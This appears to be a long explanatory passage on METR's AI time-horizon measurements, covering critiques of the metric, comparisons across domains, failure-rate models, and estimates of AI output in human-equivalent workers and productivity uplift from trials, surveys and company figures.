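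There is some evidence that this kind of error can be large. Kwa and colleagues also computed horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Its task times are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be too short mainly for the easier repairs, which would stretch the scale and make progress look faster. If that's the explanation, a change in how people assign the human times can roughly halve the doubling time. The "under 10%" result therefore applies to the errors ErnestScribbler could test, on METR's own tasks.

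### Results from 2019 to November 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported the first results. Horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. METR offered this to explain why models that beat people on many benchmarks were still not much help with day-to-day work.

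During 2025 the leading models moved into the range between one and four hours, where METR had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 and notes that their topics were public. Each task is about 7% of the evidence in that range, so a company that trained on similar problems, even by accident, could lengthen its model's time horizon without making the model much better at anything else.

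In January 2026, METR introduced Suite 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks, with 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, from the 4 hours 50 minutes that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) had given a few weeks earlier. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because some old models were no longer available and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The early years of the trend since 2019 therefore still rely on the original measurements.

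The new tasks were soon unable to measure the strongest models precisely. In January Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. The confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about two years of progress at one doubling every 207 days. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

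METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the task set and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. (It also introduces a capability index, the MCI.) Doubling times are easier to compare as growth per year:

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
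| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

Some of the rise in this table reflects changes in the tasks and the years covered, so the rise alone doesn't show that progress has tripled in speed. But even the January figure is well outside the interval METR gave in 2025.

METR can hardly time the longer tasks in the old way. Baselining typically takes about four attempts per task, and four attempts at a task that takes a working month of 167 hours would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time in the 2025 paper. The human times for the added tasks are therefore estimates, according to Newsroom America's account of the update, so measurements at that end of the scale rely on an expert's opinion of how long people would take.

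Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The fast doubling time is therefore a better guide to work that a program can check than to work that needs judgement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents achieve at work. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their agents perform the companies' own research tasks. These figures imply 80% horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. For the same models, horizons converted from Epoch AI's index to METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long.

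The gap is real, but part of it may come from the baseliners. If the two companies count the hours of their own experienced staff, METR's contractors could take 5 to 18 times as long to do the same work. That would leave a factor of roughly 2 to 8 to be explained by other differences, including messier tasks, some of which may be impossible. Impossible tasks matter a lot at an 80% success rate. If a fifth of the tasks at every length can't be done as specified, an agent that completes all the others only just reaches 80%, and a slightly worse agent has no 80% horizon.

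## Whether an hour of human task time means the same thing everywhere

A two-hour time horizon helps someone predict whether an agent can do a new task only if an hour of human work is about equally hard for the agent in every field. METR's own tasks can't show this, because nearly all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extends the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, in fields ranging from maths contests to driving.

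### Across domains

METR ran almost no new experiments for this study. Most public leaderboards give one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to fit a curve with two unknowns, the horizon and the slope. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the model's actual score. On METR's own tasks, the estimates from this shortcut were usually within 25% of those from the full method. Where a benchmark had scores for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted the slope as well.

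The human times come from different methods in different domains. For OSWorld, a benchmark on which agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations, corrected for how often people fail. For contest maths, a METR researcher who had sat the exam four times estimated how a strong student should divide three hours among 15 questions. A twofold difference between domains therefore means little.

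Time horizons for software, maths contests and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, so an agent that could handle an hour of programming could handle roughly a minute of clicking through menus. OSWorld had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, and clicking accurately takes a person almost no time.

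Horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind the others but growing about as fast. Growth rates varied elsewhere. Horizons doubled about every 3 months for contest maths and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method.

Later work on computer use also finds that short tasks can be hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that 76% of the tasks that take people over two hours are hard for agents, but so are 44% of those that take under half an hour. Tasks that take people longer are harder for agents on average, but human time underestimates the difficulty of tasks that need quick reactions or close attention to the screen.

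Cybersecurity is much closer to software. Peters (2025) put the best models' horizon on offensive tasks, such as breaking into systems, at 6 minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. A later study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, involving ten professional security experts, found a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 is four times as long, though Lyptus limited how much text the models could process. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months for models before Claude Mythos, depending on which model it leaves out, which is close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's software results.

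Horizons can also be much longer than METR's. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, collecting over 60,000 judgements. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people an hour and a half. GPT-4o, released that quarter, had a horizon of under ten minutes on METR's tasks.

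By the third quarter of 2025, success on the workers' tasks had risen only to a little over 70%, while METR's longest horizon had doubled about five times. If horizons on the workers' tasks grew equally fast, each doubling of human time changes the log-odds of success by only about 0.1, compared with 0.6 on METR's tasks. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's interpretation of the study, that human time predicted AI success poorly.

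If most models have a slope below 0.25, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. Questions about videos fell below this cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

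To see whether irrelevant footage explained this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which somebody had marked the relevant segments. The length of those segments made almost no difference either. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. The test is a little unfair to human time, though, because a person can skip through a video, and METR had no record of how long people took to answer. (Task prices on the freelance benchmark SWE-Lancer were another poor predictor of success.)

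Horizons can differ widely even between sets of tasks within METR's own suite. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that ask for the best possible result, a kind of work that Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at.

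METR also rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a single mistake has serious consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result because messy tasks are more like real work. But the 30% is a success rate rather than a time horizon, and messier tasks may also be longer, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from messiness.

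### Along the scale

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to test METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Their model gives each task its own difficulty, based largely on which systems solve it, so a five-minute task that only the strongest systems solve counts as hard. The model also fits a curve that converts human time into typical difficulty. METR assumes this curve is a straight line on a logarithmic time axis, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend as long as difficulty never falls as time increases.

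The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical half-hour task is therefore only slightly harder for AI than a typical two-minute task, although it takes people 15 times as long. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of tasks they had held back, the bent curve did better than the straight one on all 12 measures. For most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the bent curve comes from the pooled results.

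The flat stretch mainly affects systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. On METR's chart, a system with a 15-minute horizon appears nearly two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon, but in the new fit the two have similar chances of success at every task length. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so this matters more for the history of the trend than for its latest points.

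Nobody has established why the curve goes flat, but one possible cause is the time people spent reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin notes that in the baseliner recordings METR reviewed for its original paper, this often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If that share has little to do with how hard the task is, recorded times in this range will be a poor measure of difficulty.

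Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After they shifted and stretched the scale, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's method may therefore measure general ability at these tasks and express it in minutes. If so, the trend would still be real, but "15 minutes" would poorly describe the tasks a system can do.

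METR's straight-line fit can also lower an agent's measured horizon when the agent gets better at short tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper.

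Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours their data covered. The curve could have another flat stretch or a steep one.

### Across people

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR found that 80% of individual baseline attempts fall within about a factor of three of its best estimate of the task's true length, so a two-hour task could easily take one engineer 40 minutes and another six hours. METR's estimates for tasks without a usable baseline are slightly less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four.

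There is an argument that the problem goes deeper and that a task has no true length at all. Suppose that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A child who hasn't memorised the times tables needs much longer to work out 7 × 8 than an adult does. That adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in maths finishes in an hour. Few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If a modest difference in ability produces such a large difference in time, "a two-hour task" means one that takes two hours at a particular level of ability, and with better baseliners it becomes a one-hour task.

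Exponential growth in horizons would then partly reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks. If an AI system's ability improved in equal steps, the difficulty of the tasks it could do would also rise in equal steps, but the time people need for those tasks would multiply at each step.

Treating capability as proportional to hours also leads to the odd conclusion that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. METR's corrected horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on 80% horizons the update is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But other steps give similar results, and the same will happen with any quantity that more than doubles in one step.

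The length of task that models can complete grew by more hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the first increase is only 1.3, while the second, which starts from GPT-2's two seconds, is about 13. Someone could still defend measuring in hours because employers pay for hours of work, so doing tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. That claim about economic value needs economic evidence.

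The exponential picture is plausible, and METR's baseline times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis, as it predicts. But its simplest form also implies that one person should be faster than another by the same factor on every task. The advantage of METR's code maintainers over contractors ranged from 5 to 18 times, so knowing a particular project matters as well as general ability.

This affects the growth rate too. Witkin argues that experts in the right specialty might finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones hardly any faster. The longest task times would then shrink the most, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's. ErnestScribbler's worry about strong baseliners on the hardest tasks would instead imply a shorter doubling time. It's hard to say which effect is larger without timings of different kinds of people on the same tasks.

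### Ord's half-life

If hours did measure difficulty evenly, there would be a simple way to predict success at any task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life:

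chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Dividing a 60-minute task into six 10-minute steps doesn't change the chance of success, as long as the agent must get every step right. If this model is correct, it also suggests that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

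The model has no slope to fit, so it fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Beyond that, each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, each extra nine takes about two more years to reach for tasks of the same length.

The first of these predictions was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. Across AI models, though, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts three times shorter. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate at that length was still above 20%.

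Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter that lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape of 1 gives Ord's model, and a shape below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a shape below 1, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a shape of about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that the constant rate was probably wrong.

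For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the three curves predict:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 48 minutes | 71 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are hard to tell apart near the middle, and Hamilton found that they fit METR's data about equally well. At a 99% success rate, the horizons they give differ by a factor of six in this example, and by a factor of twenty according to Ord. This is another reason to distrust 99% horizons.

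Hamilton's result has another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. If some tasks are harder than others, the overall failure rate can fall over time even though the rate on each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. In the first hour the agent fails on 28% of the tasks. By the tenth hour nearly all the remaining tasks are the easier kind, and it fails on about 7% of them per hour.

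Zhao (November 2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish these two explanations, and uses repeated runs for further evidence. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the two short runs go through the risky early part twice, so their combined chance of success should match that of a single run of a task longer than two hours.

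In METR's newer data, two runs typically matched one run on a task only about 1.6 times as long, which indicates a rising failure rate. Zhao could rule out a falling or constant rate for each of the five strongest models in the older data, but only under several assumptions that the data can't confirm. The result is weaker in the newer data, and it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on.

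A rising failure rate might mean that an agent's errors accumulate. It might also mean that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs to do it, in which case later hours add more difficulty than earlier ones. Zhao says that separating the two explanations would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a different reason why longer tasks are harder: they are more likely to contain one very hard step. In this model, the task and the agent each draw random numbers, and the agent succeeds if it draws the highest. Longer tasks draw more numbers. The model produces exactly METR's logistic curve and predicts a slope of 0.69 per doubling. The measured slopes for AI models run from 0.49 to 0.78, decent agreement for such a simple model. Ord liked the idea but thought it more natural to model the agent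 as facing every step in turn, with some steps harder than others.

The spread of difficulty among equally long tasks affects estimates of time horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, accounts for this spread and finds METR's 80% horizons too long by roughly a factor of ten. METR's own alternative curves, however, mostly lengthen the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to 100%.

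### Difficulty that isn't time

All of this assumes that difficulty is related to time, which *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay critical of METR's measure, questions. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Tasks are also hard for different reasons. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is hard because of the physical work, persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war is hard because of who he is, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism is hard because nobody knows what the answer looks like.

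METR's rule against tasks that split into independent pieces deals with some of these cases. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, and METR treats a search through ten million words the same way. The canal would presumably fail this test too, since more people with shovels would finish it sooner. In the remaining tasks, each step depends on what was learned in the last one, and it's more reasonable to expect longer tasks of this kind to be harder.

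The rule doesn't help with the Putin and electromagnetism examples. Neither task could be split up, but they lack the scoring programs that all of METR's original tasks have. The essay's author suspects that tasks with scoring programs are both easier than other problems and easier to train on, so that horizons measured on them overstate what AI can do on other work.

METR accepts much of this. It advises against computing horizons where longer tasks aren't harder for models, and suggests reporting the plain success rate instead. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that horizons don't apply to every kind of task, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR still defends the growth rate of horizons on software and research tasks, which doesn't require task time to capture every kind of difficulty.

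The same post gives two possible meanings for a three-year horizon. The AI could replace a person on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or it could do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks at the time involved going back and forth with a person, so the post concludes that there is no right choice between them.

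## Counting AI output in human-equivalent workers and labour hours

People often measure how much work an AI system does in human-equivalent workers, whereas a time horizon describes the length of task it can manage. One human-equivalent worker is the AI output said to match that of one person working full time, as in the claim "our AI equals a thousand engineers". Estimates based on computer chips run into the millions of workers. Researchers who study what staff get done with AI find much smaller effects, from a slowdown in one early trial to a self-reported tripling of speed.

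### From chips to workers

The usual calculation is:

workers = (available computing power / computing power per running copy) × speed relative to a person

If a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model at once, and each copy works five times as fast as a person, the company has 50,000 human-equivalent workers. Running the copies around the clock covers three eight-hour shifts, which raises the count to 150,000 full-time workers. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that applies this kind of calculation to future AI as capable as people, estimates the computing power per copy in several ways, including one based on the human brain.

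In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* arrived at about 7 million. The estimate counts tokens, which are the pieces of text a language model works with, each about three quarters of a word. These are its inputs:

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips OpenAI uses to run models | equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100s |
| Arithmetic operations per day | about 10^25 |
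| Operations per GPT-5 token | 100 to 600 billion |
| Tokens per day, calculated from the chips | 10 to 100 trillion |
| Tokens per day, calculated from ChatGPT usage | about 20 trillion |
| Tokens per day, combined estimate | about 19 trillion |

It's hard to say how many tokens a human workday is worth, and Epoch AI tried two conversions. The first uses a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which makes 19 trillion tokens a day equivalent to about 80 million workers. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically needs for a METR task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday is worth 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same output is equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

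An older method divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 operations a second. This gives only about 100,000 workers. The same chips can count as anything from 100,000 to 80 million workers, depending on the conversion. Unlike a foot-pound, a token is not a fixed amount of work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it. The 7 million figure also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do.

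Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar estimate for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In the first quarter of 2027, the leading company has chips equivalent to 7 million H100s and uses 6% of them to run 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each producing 230 tokens a second. Dean puts this at around 20 times human thinking speed, so the copies count as 6 million human researchers. But Dean's figures imply that people think at 10 words a second, while Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute is about 6.3 words a second. At Epoch AI's speed, the same copies would count as about 8 million people.

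Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies, or "workers", that the same hardware can support. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips in the forecast could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster copies each run at 30 times the speed, but together they produce about one-fifteenth as many tokens.

The count also changes as the software that runs the models improves. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, and computing capacity 2.6 times. Dividing computing power by a fixed amount per copy would have missed much of that growth. The count also depends on which model the agents use. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based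 on efficient open models.

### From agent hours to hours saved

Suppose an agent attempts a task that takes a person 4 hours. The agent runs for 20 minutes and succeeds half the time, and someone needs 30 minutes to check each result.

- Ignoring failures: 4 hours / ⅓ hour = 12 human hours per agent hour
- Allowing for failures: 12 × 0.5 = 6 human hours per agent hour
- Human time saved per attempt: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 hours

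Calling this agent "twelve workers" counts every attempt as finished work. Six workers is a fair measure of its output, but that figure leaves out the time a person needs to check the work, which soon limits how much can be used. One person can check 16 attempts in an eight-hour day. The agent makes that many in 5 hours 20 minutes, so a second agent would add nothing unless somebody else checked its work. Eight of the 16 attempts succeed, and they are worth 32 human hours, so each day of checking yields four workdays of finished work, however many agents the company runs.

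The gain is smaller still if all 16 tasks have to be finished. By hand they would take 64 hours. With the agent, the person spends 8 hours checking and 32 hours doing the eight failed tasks, or 40 hours in total, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast. Rerunning the agent might fix a few of the failures, but agents tend to fail consistently on the same tasks.

Checking may also take longer than 30 minutes. METR (2025) ran agents on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. According to METR's summary, code that scores well on automatic tests often still has problems with testing, formatting or quality, so someone has to fix it as well as read it.

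### Adding up copies

Twelve copies working at human speed and one copy working twelve times as fast both count as twelve workers. They would take equally long to translate twelve separate books. But on a year-long project in which each month's work depends on the previous month's results, the fast copy could finish in a month, while the twelve slower copies would still need most of the year. Kwa (2026), a note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, therefore separates serial uplift, which is like making every researcher several times faster, from parallel uplift, which is like having several times as many researchers.

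Hours worked in parallel usually produce less than hours worked in series, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Copies of one model probably have a further disadvantage, since they tend to know the same things and make the same mistakes. Estimates like Epoch AI's and Dean's don't account for these effects.

Even a very fast worker may have to wait for something else. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest takes as long as before. Computer engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law:

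overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If k is 12, the naive figure from the example above, and AI speeds up half the working time (s = 0.5), the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, a speed-up of 1.8.

| Share of the job sped up | 2 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
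|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10 |

For a job that is half coding, the difference between good and perfect coding agents is small. When Anthropic's agents began writing most of its code, human review became the bottleneck, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In Dean's forecast, the bottleneck is computing power for experiments. The 6 million human-equivalent researchers make AI research only four times as fast, and the company in the forecast gives them no more than 6% of its chips because giving them more would leave too few to test its ideas.

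### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates the effect with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI then halves the time per piece of code, and the engineer writes eight a day instead of four.

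- Uplift on old tasks: the original day's work took 8 hours and now takes 6, a gain of 33%.
- Uplift on new tasks: the new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%.
- Uplift in value: somewhere in between. If value is the square root of documents times code, it rises from 4 to 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gaps widen as the speed-up grows. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard that isn't very important to the project. If such a task would have taken 20 hours by hand, counting it as 20 hours of labour saved exaggerates the benefit, because nobody would have done it without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the ordering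 of the three measures mathematically, under the strong assumptions that people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much AI speeds up each task.

METR applies this to an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found regular use of Claude in about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and an 80% cut in the time those tasks take. Under Amdahl's law, these figures give a gain of about 10%. Tamkin and McCrory get 17% because they allow for some shift towards the faster tasks. METR still thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at and the 80% saving may not apply to other work in the same category.

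### Trials and surveys

The most direct way to measure how much labour AI saves is to have people work with and without it. In METR's first trial, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

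METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The 47 new developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who gain most from AI were the least willing to give it up. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Timing the work was also difficult, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

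*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes expressing results in "2022-unassisted-engineer hours". Fixing the type of worker would keep the labour hour from changing as AI tools improve, much as setting the horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds per minute fixed that unit. But new measurements require engineers willing to work without AI, who are becoming scarce. Old timings could be used instead only for tasks that AI models haven't seen in training.

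Surveys are a much cheaper way to estimate AI's effect on output. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that it made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One question asked how long the last month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the second question, because splitting work among several people requires coordination, but didn't clearly find them. Perhaps respondents didn't take this extra work into account.

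There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

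### Company figures

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far Claude had automated the company's research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its automation from 0 to 5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

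Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude at level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but none reached level 5, full autonomy.

The 26% does not mean that Claude does a quarter of Anthropic's labour. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed workload without using any human time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. But supervision takes time, and Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the actual speed-up could be lower or higher. Part of the rise from under 1% also comes from the threshold. A task that moves from just below level 4 to just above it adds its full weight to the index, however small the change in human effort.

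OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Suppose staff hand 100 three-hour tasks, or 300 hours of work, to an AI, and checking each result takes 30 minutes. At a 46% success rate, they spend 50 hours checking and 162 hours doing the failed tasks themselves, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's success rates range from 25% for writing the code that runs models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs. For tasks of the same length, those rates would give speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.7. An average across all tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks people hand over.

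OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of agent running time, summed across agents that often run simultaneously, and doesn't show that researchers are 3.1 times as productive. An agent that spends eight hours failing adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

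### Different speed-ups for the same staff

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa estimated what the true gain might be by assuming that researchers still spend half their time on code, as they did before, that new code is as useful per line as old code, and that AI helps with nothing else. If the value of their work is the square root of the product of their code and their other work, eight times as much code makes their work √8, or about 2.8, times as valuable.

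Kwa then converts this into overall research progress with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the uplift to the power 0.55 because progress also depends on computing power. METR's definitions of uplift on old and new tasks give two more figures from the same assumptions:

| Quantity compared | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per day | 8 times |
| Speed on the tasks staff do now | 4.5 times |
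| Value of a researcher's work | 2.8 times |
| Speed on the tasks staff did in 2024 | 1.8 times |
| Overall research progress | 1.8 times |

All five figures describe the same people using the same tools. The value figure also depends on how useful the extra code is. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is padded that much, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the gain in value is about 2.1 times. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, thinks much of the code could also have very low value. That might leave 2.5 times as much real code and a gain in value of about 1.6 times. Kwa's own central estimate of the gain in value is 2.5 times.

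Anthropic's staff have reported a larger gain, about fourfold. METR suspects that survey respondents compare how long their current tasks would take with and without AI, which measures uplift on new tasks. That uplift is 4.5 in the table, so the staff could be reporting their speed fairly accurately and still be overstating the value of the gain.

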